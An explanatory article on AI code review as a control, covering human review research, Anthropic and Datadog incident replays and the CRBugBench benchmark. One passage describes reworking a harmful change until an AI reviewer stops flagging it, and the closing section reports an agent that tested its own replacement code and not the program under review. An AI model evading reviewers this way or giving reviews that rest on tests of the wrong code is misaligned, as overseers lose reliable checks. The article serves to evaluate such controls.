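# Automated AI code review as a control, with and without a human reviewer at the merge

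## What code review is and what it controls

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program, usually before the edit becomes part of the product. Software companies have relied on it for decades, partly to catch mistakes and partly so that no engineer can alter a product alone. Until recently people did the reviewing, but AI models now write much of the code and do a growing share of the reviews. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, showing that GitHub's Copilot product has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. Some teams let edits into the product without a second person reading them. Whether this is safe depends on what the human reviewer was contributing, and how reliably.

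### The life of a change

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders above 50 euros and wants to include orders of exactly 50. An engineer, or an AI model following the engineer's instructions, takes a private copy of the shop's code and replaces "greater than 50" with "greater than or equal to 50". That edit, with a short description, is a *change*. GitHub calls it a pull request and Meta calls it a diff. It doesn't affect customers yet, because the company builds the running shop from a shared codebase that still has the old line.

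The engineer uploads the change to a review tool, and automatic checks begin. Tests run the program on prepared cases and compare the results with the expected ones, for example that a customer pays for shipping on an order of 49.99 euros but not on one of 50. Static analysis tools examine the code without running it and flag known patterns of error. Then a reviewer opens the change, compares the old and new lines side by side, and writes comments. She may ask whether the 50-euro threshold applies before or after a discount voucher, which no test covers because nobody had thought of it. The engineer answers or amends the code, the reviewer approves the change, and it enters the shared codebase in a step called the *merge*.

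Approval at Google has three parts, according to a book by its engineers on their working methods. A colleague confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language checks that it follows the house style. One person often covers all three. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined about nine million changes at Google and found that the median change was 24 lines long, had one reviewer, and took under four hours from start to finish.

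After the merge, the company builds a new version of the shop and usually releases it gradually, perhaps to one customer in a hundred at first, while engineers watch error counts and sales. If the change makes every order ship free, they do a *rollback*, which restores the previous version. They may also *revert* the change, which removes it from the shared codebase. A failure serious enough for the company to record and investigate is called an *incident*.

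Auditors would call each of these steps a *control*, meaning a step that is intended to prevent or detect a harmful outcome and that someone can check is working. Gradual release is a good control for faults that quickly show up in a metric someone is watching, but a poor one for a leak of customer data, which may not affect any metric and which a rollback cannot undo. Review before the merge matters more for faults of that kind.

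### What review is for

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects, but Google introduced it mainly for other reasons. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the aim was to force developers to write code others could understand, and to make sure more than one person knew each piece of it. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists security and oversight among the benefits the company discovered later. A reviewer also checks intent, meaning whether the change does what its author says and whether anyone should want it done, as with the question about the voucher.

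Oversight is the purpose of code review that matters most to auditors. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on security, describes review as a form of multi-party authorization, under which no individual can submit a change alone. A related auditing principle is *separation of duties*, under which no one person or system may both make and approve a change. Before the system that runs Google's programs starts one with access to sensitive data, it checks that the code came through the review process, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. The check applies to a malicious employee, an outsider using a stolen account, and someone given access by mistake.

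Code review that works against accidents may still do little against sabotage. Spradlin and colleagues say that review and automated testing significantly reduce the mistakes that lead engineers to introduce security holes. For holes planted on purpose, they say only that review makes the attack more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and that it gives no protection if insiders collude or an outsider takes over several employees' accounts. They add that review has to be mandatory, because an adversary would skip an optional one, and that the reviewer has to understand the change to avoid rubber-stamping it.

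Code review controls accidental bugs better than deliberate ones because attackers adapt to the reviewer. A team that reviews nine changes in ten, chosen at random, still gets most of the benefit against accidents, but an attacker will use the tenth. AI review has a similar weakness, since someone with private access to the same model could rework a harmful change until the model no longer flagged it. An AI reviewer's good score on accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones.

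### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100 changes, ten of which contain one bug each, and reports twelve defects, of which seven are real. Its *detection rate*, which researchers also call recall, is seven out of ten, or 70%. The other five reports are *false positives*, and a developer who investigates all twelve reports wastes time on those five.

The authors fix the seven bugs. All 100 changes then merge, with three bugs still in them. Over the following months, customers run into two of these. They are *escaped bugs*, meaning bugs that passed review and that someone found after the merge. Nobody notices the third. Engineers revert one of the two faulty changes and repair the other with a further edit. They also revert a sound change because the marketing department has cancelled the campaign it was for. The *revert rate* is the share of merged changes that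 are later undone, here two in 100, or 2%.

The revert rate therefore counts one change that had nothing wrong with it and misses two that had bugs, so a low rate doesn't rule out many defects. The detection rate is hard to measure because, outside an invented example, nobody knows the total number of bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers against bugs that people confirmed and fixed, some during review and some after the merge, so its total leaves out any bug that nobody noticed. Its main measure, *recall@5*, credits a bug only if it appears among the reviewer's top five findings, because a reviewer that listed forty possible defects on every change might catch nearly every bug, but people might stop reading its findings.

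### How well people review

Code review began as a formal procedure called the *inspection*, which Michael Fagan set out in 1976. It involved planning, individual preparation, a meeting of authors and reviewers in one room, and a follow-up. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and Sadowski and colleagues describe how lighter methods replaced them. Open-source projects sent proposed changes to a mailing list, and later they and companies adopted web tools in which one or two people comment when they have time. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) point out that the lighter form dropped the checks that had kept inspections reliable, and that findings about inspections do not automatically apply to it.

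*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a paper from Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. The 15% figure doesn't justify the title. A blog post in reply, Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. If a reviewer caught every bug but also wrote many comments about naming, only 15% of their comments might concern defects. The same caution applies to Google's survey, in which 2 of 44 engineers said that the comments on a recent change had found a bug, because most of those changes may have had no bug to find.

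In the Microsoft data, developers judged a third of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third time there. The useful share began to fall noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files.

In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied Mozilla, where at least one reviewer must evaluate every change. For each later fix, they took the lines that the fix removed and traced them to the change that had last touched them. By this method, 54% of reviewed changes had introduced a bug. That figure is probably too high. In a hand check of 100 commits, 9% of the suspect changes involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. The method also treated every commit with a number from Mozilla's bug tracker as a fix, although the tracker numbered other work too, such as the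 import of a software library. Even a figure well below 54% would mean that reviewers approved many changes that contained bugs.

Planting bugs in code and counting how many reviewers find them measures the detection rate directly. In *Less is More*, 150 volunteers, most of them working engineers, reviewed a change with two security holes. Of the 33 who received no special instructions, one noticed that an error message exposed sensitive data, and seven noticed that the code protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be breakable. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the first hole and 25 found the second. Also giving reviewers a checklist brought no measurable improvement. One participant who missed the MD5 problem had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code online with little at stake, so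 the absolute rates may not hold inside a company. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, since they did not differ significantly in experience.

An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), gave each of 146 developers a code change that failed to check user input. For some, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which an intruder enters database commands into a form. For the rest, the flaw was a missing check on a quantity, with no obvious attack. Overall, 45% found the flaw, and another 14% found it after being warned that one existed. Of those who never found it, 91% had the missing quantity check, so familiar dangers are evidently much easier to spot.

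Routine code review seems to produce few comments about security. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of review comments in OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects, concerned a security defect. The most common kinds were race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of two operations), crashes and resource leaks, which are mostly accidental. The count doesn't include security defects that passed without comment.

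### What AI does in review, and who is left

Software took over part of code review well before language models. By 2018 Google had 110 static analyzers posting results next to human reviewers' comments, and it fixed or turned off any whose results engineers too often marked as not useful. Static analyzers mostly find problems that somebody has described in advance. Researchers then trained neural networks on past reviews to write comments. Yang and colleagues describe current AI reviewers as language models that can search the surrounding code and use development tools before they report.

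"AI review" can now refer to any of three jobs. A model may *comment* on a change by listing the defects it detects. It may *rate the risk* of a change, assigning it a *risk tier* that determines how many people, if any, must approve it. Or it may *approve* the change, which allows the merge to go ahead. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats deciding which changes deserve attention as a separate task from reviewing them.

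The consequences of a model's mistake depend on which job it is doing. If a commenting model overlooks the voucher problem, the human reviewer can still raise it. If a rating model wrongly puts a change to the payment system in the lowest tier, a person may never open it, even though no model has found the code correct. If an approving model overlooks the problem, the change merges. Skill at one job is also poor evidence of skill at another, since a one-character edit can be free of bugs but be in code where a mistake would be ruinous. Osmani keeps the jobs separate in his own open-source projects. AI agents sort incoming changes by risk, he spends his time on the dangerous ones, and he makes every merge decision himself.

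Control depends on which people remain in the process. *Independent human review* means that a person who neither wrote the change nor directed the AI that wrote it has read and approved the change before the merge.

| Arrangement | Who reads the change before merge | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviews | An independent person | That person |
| AI comments, a human approves | An AI reviewer and an independent person | The independent person |
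| The author is the only human | An AI reviewer, and the author if they choose | Software or the author |
| No human is involved | An AI reviewer | Software |

When AI comments are added to human review, they influence what the reviewer finds. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Teams can also skip human review. Osmani quotes figures covering 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges with no review at all rose by 31%. On those teams, some changes would realistically go unreviewed without an AI reviewer.

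When a change's author is the only human involved, that person still knows what the change is for. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now works alone and ships about 40 changes a day. Chen writes detailed plans and lets 20 to 30 AI agents carry them out. An automated gate checks the code before merge, and Chen has largely stopped reading it. That may be a reasonable way to guard against mistakes in a one-person business. In a company, it would let one employee change the product without another person's approval, and the automated gate would restrain that employee only if they could not change its settings.

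If no human is involved, the check on intent also disappears, unless a person made it earlier when setting the task. Yang and colleagues call the extreme case, in which AI both writes and reviews the code, a "lights-off" software factory. Releasing code that no second person has read is not new. Google's account of its deployment checks, last updated in May 2024, lists two kinds of work that are poorly suited to human review beforehand: the iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. Google uses other controls to compensate in these cases.

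## Replaying past incidents at Anthropic and Datadog

To find out whether an AI reviewer would prevent failures, a company can start with an *incident replay*. Engineers find the past changes that caused incidents, run the reviewer on each one as though it had not yet been merged, and count how often it points out the fault. The method takes few resources and tests the reviewer on bugs that did real damage. Looking back in this way, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a catch rate of about a third, and Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other companies' systems, got about 22%. These results are evidence that AI review catches some serious bugs that people miss, but they don't show how well the same reviewer would do without people.

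### Anthropic's one-third figure

At Anthropic, an AI reviewer built on Claude reads proposed code changes before they merge. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article on how AI is speeding up AI development, reports a retrospective analysis of this tool. The analysis found that if the tool had reviewed every change, it "would have caught roughly a third of the bugs" behind past claude.ai incidents before those bugs reached customers.

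The article leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the claim, including the number of incidents, the period they cover, and the number of false positives. It also doesn't name the Claude model, although the choice of model can change the result. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic re-tested its reviewer on a single Claude Code bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Nor does the article define "caught", which could mean that the reviewer named the exact fault or only that it commented on the right file.

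In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, repeats the figure but says "the automated processes we have now implemented" would have caught the bugs. Those processes include static analysis tools and several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, so it is unclear whether one reviewer or the whole set would have caught that third. Clinton also says the reviewers can draw on a memory of past incidents. That is sensible in daily use, but in a replay it could give the reviewer notes on the very bugs it is supposed to find. Anthropic doesn't say whether it switched the memory off.

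### Datadog's replay with Codex

The fullest account of Datadog's replay is *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), a customer story published by OpenAI, whose coding agent, Codex, did well in the replay. Datadog's engineers had often ignored suggestions from earlier AI reviewers as too shallow or too noisy. Datadog then let Codex review every pull request in one of its largest repositories, and engineers rated the comments with a thumbs up or down.

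To find out whether Codex could prevent failures, the team reconstructed the pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each one as if the original review were still open. It then asked the engineers who had owned those incidents whether Codex's feedback would have made a difference. They said it would have in "more than 10 cases, or roughly 22%" of the incidents examined. OpenAI doesn't give the total, but eleven cases would mean about 50 incidents, and twelve would mean about 55.

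Codex did better than any other tool in the comparison, though OpenAI doesn't name the others or give their scores. The best of several scores on one set of incidents is usually partly due to luck, so Codex would probably do a little worse on a new set.

Datadog has used replay more than once. Tessl's *Datadog Deleted All Its AI Context. It Worked* (2026) describes replayed pull requests as an early part of the company's testing of AI agents. The page accompanies a podcast interview with Simon Boudrias, who leads the group responsible for Datadog's developer tools. An outage proves that a change was harmful, but someone still has to decide whether a given comment would have stopped it. The page is therefore only partly right that the test "writes itself" when the correct answer is "this caused an outage".

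Replay is better for comparing tools than for estimating what percentage of incidents a tool would catch, because an unusually hard set of incidents lowers every tool's score. The comparison also becomes less reliable if engineers keep adjusting a reviewer until it does well on the same 50 incidents, because its score will then overstate how well it does on new ones.

### What a replay says about removing people

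The changes in Datadog's replay had already passed code review, so the test measures *added* detection, the share of bugs missed by people that the AI reviewer catches. An ordinary detection rate would also include the bugs that people caught. This design supports OpenAI's conclusion that Codex complements human judgment. Anthropic doesn't say who reviewed the changes behind its incidents, but those bugs had also got past whatever checks were in place.

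Suppose 100 serious bugs a year turn up in a company's proposed changes. Human reviewers catch 60, and the other 40 reach customers. If the company adds an AI reviewer that catches a third of those 40, only about 27 reach customers, which is a large improvement.

Once the company removes the human reviewers, the AI reviewer also has to find the 60 bugs they had been catching. If it finds 45 of them, the 15 it misses are added to the 27 that both had missed, and 42 bugs reach customers, slightly more than the 40 that did when people reviewed alone. It would have to catch 47 of the 60 to match them. An incident replay can't test whether it would, however well Anthropic or Datadog ran theirs, because the bugs that human reviewers stopped never became incidents and so weren't in the replay.

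The reviewer's catch rate may also depend on who wrote the code. Anthropic says the engineers who wrote the code behind its past incidents are among the best in the world at building such systems. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. A reviewer that catches a third of the engineers' mistakes may catch a larger or smaller share of the mistakes made by a model like itself.

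### Lenient judges and noisy reviewers

Datadog's judges already knew which incident each change had led to when they assessed the AI reviewer's comments. For example, a change might shorten the time a program waits for a database, and an outage might follow when the database slows down. If the AI reviewer had written, "Consider what happens if the database is slow," an engineer who spent a night on that outage would read the comment as a warning. On the day of the review, though, it might have been the fourth of six comments, and the author of the change might have replied that the database is never slow.

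OpenAI says Codex's comments at Datadog included pointing out missing tests where one service depends on another. The same comment applies to many changes that never cause trouble. The incident owners could judge whether a comment concerned the real cause better than they could judge whether anyone would have acted on it, especially since Datadog's engineers had learned to ignore earlier tools.

An author who takes a review comment seriously still has to repair the fault correctly. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six AI models review short Python and Java programs, explain any fault and propose a fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. The rate for incidents is probably no higher, because a fault that spans several services is harder to repair than one short function.

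Fixes can also do harm. When Farrag's models rejected programs that still counted as correct after a closer check, 28.9% of their edits broke the program or failed to run. Imbue (2026) describes a review that spoiled a correct repair to the web browser qutebrowser. The reviewer rightly complained that the repair had no tests. Imbue found that a weaker AI agent acting on such complaints sometimes changes more than the review asked for.

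False positives are the largest gap in both companies' figures. A reviewer that wrote "this could cause an outage" on every change would be right every time in a replay made up only of outages. The scores also depend on what counts as "caught". According to Clinton's article, Anthropic's reviewers now leave substantive comments on 54% of pull requests, up from 16%. If any such comment counted as a catch, a reviewer commenting at that rate would score about 54% even if its comments had nothing to do with the incidents. Anthropic presumably used a stricter test, but it hasn't said which.

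Developers of AI reviewers can accept more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described different choices. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it accepted a modest loss of recall in its Codex reviewer because people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code team chose high recall, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. That difference alone could explain the gap between a third and 22%, so the gap doesn't show that Claude is the better reviewer.

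False alarms matter more when bad changes are rarer. At the rates Farrag measured, 100 programs of which 10 are buggy would produce 9.9 correct rejections and 5.3 false ones, so about a third of the rejections would be wrong. With 30 buggy programs, the share falls to 12%. An incident replay includes only bad changes, so it can't produce false alarms about sound ones. In daily work, most changes are sound. If one change in 1,000 were buggy and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, engineers would investigate about 59 false alarms for each real bug. Farrag's programs were short, self-contained functions, so the rate for real changes will differ, and a replay can't measure it.

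### How wide "a third" is

Suppose a company replays 30 incidents and its AI reviewer catches 10. The observed share is a third. If the 30 are a random sample of the incidents that the company is prone to, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of incidents, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 1/3 and n = 30, the formula gives 0.35 ± 0.16, or 19% to 51%, so the reviewer's true catch rate for such bugs might be as low as one in five or as high as one in two.

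| Incidents caught | Incidents replayed | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |
| 11 | 50 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| 100 | 300 | 33% | 28% to 39% |

The middle row uses the smallest numbers that fit OpenAI's description of the Datadog replay, and its interval includes one third. Even if Anthropic and Datadog had used the same method on similar incidents, a sample of that size would be too small to distinguish their results.

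The formula accounts only for chance variation in which incidents occurred. It does not account for a lenient judge or a reviewer with notes on the answers, and a larger sample would not correct for either. Past incidents are also not a random sample of future ones, since the code, its authors and the company's other checks all change. Failures that nobody noticed, such as a quiet data leak, are missing from the record.

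### What a better replay would include

Researchers who build tests for AI reviewers have already solved some of these problems. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each preserved with the whole codebase as it stood just before the first human review. A company could do the same with the pull requests behind its incidents. It would also have to remove anything written later, including the incident report and any memory the reviewer keeps, and prefer incidents more recent than the model's training data.

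Half of the pull requests in *SWR-Bench* had known problems and half were clean. Zeng and colleagues matched the two halves for size, so that a reviewer could not score well just by flagging large changes, and they counted any comment on a clean change as a false positive. The best combination they tested, a review tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the known problems, but only about 17% of its findings matched one. Current models are much stronger, but a replay limited to flawed changes would have produced the 23% figure without revealing the 17%.

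*Sphinx* (2026), another benchmark, also includes 50 confirmed bug-free changes in every 500, partly to discourage overly negative reviewers. A company's replay needs a larger share, because harmless changes far outnumber the ones that cause incidents.

Finding truly harmless changes takes work. In Farrag's study, reviewers appeared to reject 16% of correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then searched for inputs that made the supposedly correct programs fail, and found defects in 79 of them. With the labels corrected, the false-rejection rate fell to 5.9%. The search concentrated on programs the reviewers had rejected, so the corrected rate may be slightly too low, but many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. A company should therefore choose changes that have run in production for a long time, and have someone investigate the AI reviewer's objections before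 counting them as mistakes.

The engineers who judge the AI reviewer's comments should not know which changes caused incidents, and they should come from other teams, since anyone who worked on an incident would recognise the change. Suppose they receive the comments on 30 incident changes and 270 harmless ones, shuffled together, and say for each change whether the comments would have made them hold the merge. If they would hold 12 of the 30 (40%) and 27 of the 270 (10%), the comments separate dangerous changes from safe ones. If they would hold 40% of both groups, the comments are no better than chance. Afterwards, someone else compares the comments on the 12 with a description of each bug, written before the replay began, and counts only the comments that identify the actual fault.

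A narrow question about matching is also easier to answer consistently than a broad one about quality. Zeng and colleagues asked human experts which of two reviews was better, then had a language model choose by two methods. The model agreed with the experts more closely when it counted matches with known problems than when it gave each review an overall score. Datadog asked whether the feedback "would have made a difference", and a written description of the bug would similarly provide a specific problem to check the feedback against.

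One run per change isn't enough either. When Farrag reran the same models on 167 supposedly correct programs they had rejected, 28 of the rejections became acceptances. A company that reports the best of several runs will overstate what a single review would catch.

The cleanest way to remove hindsight is to collect the comments before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic already runs new AI reviewers in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they post comments for human approval until they have earned trust. Its security team also tries to slip malicious changes past them. If the company kept those comments and waited for incidents, it could check what the reviewer had written about each faulty change, and how often it had written something similar about changes that turned out to be fine. This would take months and require enough incidents to narrow the interval.

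## CRBugBench: testing AI reviewers on 1,800 changes with known bugs

The CRBugBench benchmark includes bugs that people caught in review as well as bugs that escaped, unlike a replay of past incidents. Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft released it in October 2026 with 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases. The best AI reviewer they tested found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source changes. AI reviewers did much worse on the private code. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of their findings are wrong.

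### Where the bugs came from

Many earlier benchmarks scored AI reviewers against human reviewers' comments. An AI reviewer got no credit for finding a bug the humans missed, and it lost marks for not repeating their style comments. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned human comments into tests, then checked whether a coding agent that had read the AI's review could write a fix that passed them. Tests make the scoring more objective, but what counts as a problem still depends on the human comments. Yang and colleagues instead used bugs that someone had confirmed and fixed.

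In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. To find such cases, the researchers started with 1.4 million review discussions from popular projects in Python, Rust, C#, Java, and JavaScript or TypeScript. They discarded comments that came from bots or the change's own author, as well as those the author had rejected. They then sampled 8,639 discussions from across each project's history and used a language model to remove those that weren't about bugs, such as discussions of style or naming. This left 865 discussions.

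The other half are escaped bugs. The researchers traced each fix back to the change that had last touched the corrected lines, much as Kononenko and colleagues did at Mozilla, and used that earlier change as the review task. This method, known as SZZ after its three inventors, can wrongly identify a change that only reformatted a line as the source of the bug.

To limit such errors, Yang and colleagues kept at most twelve fixes per project, choosing those with the largest share of corrected lines traced to a single change. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether each of those changes had introduced the bug, and rejected 432 of 1,168. The filters make the answer key more reliable, but they probably also favour bugs caused by a single change over those caused by several.

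As a final check, the researchers examined 40 bugs by hand. They counted a bug as valid if it was a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the material available. Of the 40, 37 passed (92.5%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 97%). If about one bug in thirteen is invalid, even a perfect reviewer would score only about 92%, so the true detection rates may be slightly higher than the published ones.

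### Running and marking a review

Each AI reviewer works in a container, an isolated copy of the project as it stood before the change. The researchers deleted all later history so that the reviewer could not look up the fix. They also restricted its internet access and instructed it not to cheat. The reviewer receives the change with its title and description, and it can search the surrounding code and run programs. Nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings, ranked by severity.

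The container did not block all internet access. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 pages from a web archive and ran the new code on some of them. It reported that the code extracted an identifier from only two of nine livestream pages. This was good testing, and an AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating, but a reviewer with that access might also be able to reach the project's later bug reports.

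Three models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, compare each finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether they match. This reduces the risk that a judge will favour reviews by its own model family. The researchers also judged 40 reviews themselves. Their agreement with the panel had a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

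### How many bugs the reviewers found

The table shows recall@5, the share of bugs that appeared among a reviewer's top five findings, for five of the ten models tested. Cost and time are averages per review.

| Model | Bugs people caught before merge | Escaped bugs | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 | 4.5 |
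| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught in these open-source changes, so if it had replaced those reviewers, it would have missed about one in five of the bugs they caught. It would also have found nearly two thirds of the bugs they missed, and together the reviewers and the model would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs in the set. All ten models did worse on the bugs reviewers missed than on the ones they caught. The missed bugs may be harder to find, but some of the gap may come from errors in the answer key, since tracing a fix back to the change that introduced the bug is less reliable than reading a reviewer's comment.

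Averaged over both halves, the detection rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Much of that rise came from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 reported about two findings per change, so it seldom used its allowance of five, while Opus 5 reported about six. If only the first finding counts, the rate rose from 36% to 42%. A team therefore gets most of the improvement only if someone reads past the first comment.

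Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. The researchers give other differences in percentage points, and if they do so here, a reviewer that found 71.9% of bugs in public code might find only about 46% in private code. The two private codebases belong to a large company and average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones, and that difference accounts for a fifth of the drop. Part of the rest may be because the models could have been trained on the public projects but not the private ones. The private result is probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to rely on an AI reviewer.

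### What makes a bug hard to find

Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of a change's size, its purpose and the kind of bug in it. The results are *odds ratios*, which multiply the odds of detection (the number of bugs found for each one missed). A reviewer that finds half the bugs has odds of 1, and an odds ratio of 2.62 would raise those odds to 2.62, or 72% of bugs found. The last column below applies each ratio to a bug that would otherwise have a 50% chance of detection.

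| Feature of the change or the bug | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of files | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is much larger | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability | 0.45 | 31% |

"Much larger" means one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale of changed lines. Bug fixes are compared with new features, and usability bugs with bugs that make the program do the wrong thing. Programming language made no significant difference, and neither did project size once the regression controlled for the size of the change. These are all associations, so splitting a large change in two would not necessarily improve detection by the amount shown.

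The effect of size also appears in a much larger dataset. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) followed AI review tools on public GitHub projects. The tools' combined score for detection and precision was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because they missed more problems.

Small changes aren't always easy to review, though. A one-line edit to a shared setting may break a program in another folder, and a reviewer can discover that only by looking beyond the edit. Bug fixes are also hard to review, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

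### How the reviewers fail

When reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models opened the right file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Claude Opus 5 commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%. A team that counted any comment on the faulty file as a catch would overestimate how many bugs its reviewer finds.

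The models missed some bugs because they relied on what the change's author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the same file against it. Relying on the author is a particular weakness in a control because the person or AI that wrote the faulty code usually wrote the description as well.

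Running the code would expose some of these errors, but the reviewers seldom ran it. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code made up 8%. Running code helped in the review of a change to GitExtensions, where Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and built a small test project, which showed that the published program would lack a file it needed.

### What extra computing buys

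A team can try to improve a reviewer by changing its instructions, having several agents review the same change, or letting the model reason longer. Yang and colleagues tested the first two on GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 57.3% of bugs in its ordinary configuration. The table shows gains in percentage points of recall@5, averaged over both kinds of bugs.

| Configuration | Gain | Cost compared with one ordinary review |
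|---|---|---|
| Instructions to explore and report more | 5.3 | 0.9 times |
| A second agent revises the first review | 2.2 | 2.1 times |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 3.5 | 3.6 times |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 2.5 | 3.5 times |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 4.7 | 5.5 times |
| One agent delegates parts to others | 1.2 | 3.6 times |

Better instructions produced the largest gain and slightly reduced the cost. The ordinary instructions tell the reviewer to report only important findings, which apparently leads it to discard some real bugs. With the better instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 1.5 more findings per change. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.8 points and cost 10% more.

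The instructions did not help Claude Opus 5, however. It wrote about four more findings per change, and its recall@5 fell slightly. It already reports far more findings than the older models, so the instructions mostly gave people more to read. A team that tuned its instructions for one model would have to test them again on the next.

Moving GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, but made each review 23 times as expensive. The software around the model also affects cost. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 started an average of nine helper agents per review. In GitHub's Copilot tool, it started none, cost much less and found more bugs.

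### The missing false positives

Like the company replays, CRBugBench contains only faulty changes, so it can't show how often an AI reviewer would block a sound one. The judges check only whether the reviewer found the known bug. They don't grade Claude Opus 5's other findings, about five per change, which could be real bugs that nobody has fixed, sensible suggestions or mistakes.

Other studies suggest that the unmarked findings matter. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports tests on 200 changes in which Claude Code detected up to 28.9% of the known issues but made 4,580 comments, about 23 per change. Only 7.2% of those comments matched a known issue. A rival tool filtered out comments contradicted by the code, and 33.9% of its comments matched a known issue, but it found only 20% of the issues.

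Some comments that match nothing on the list are still correct. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues used 50 changes in which experts had listed 136 problems, and found 41 further concerns that at least three AI tools had raised independently. They also had experts judge 150 comments from deployed tools, and the experts considered 60.7% to be about real issues. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks.

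Useful comments don't guarantee detection either. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 changes with known defects. AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the defects. Developers surveyed about the tool might therefore rate it favourably even if it is a weak control.

A reviewer can also reject correct code. Farrag gave a coding agent 157 buggy programs and 143 correct ones, with permission to run them. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones, or 18.2%. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. Its tests in those runs therefore gave no evidence about the program under review.

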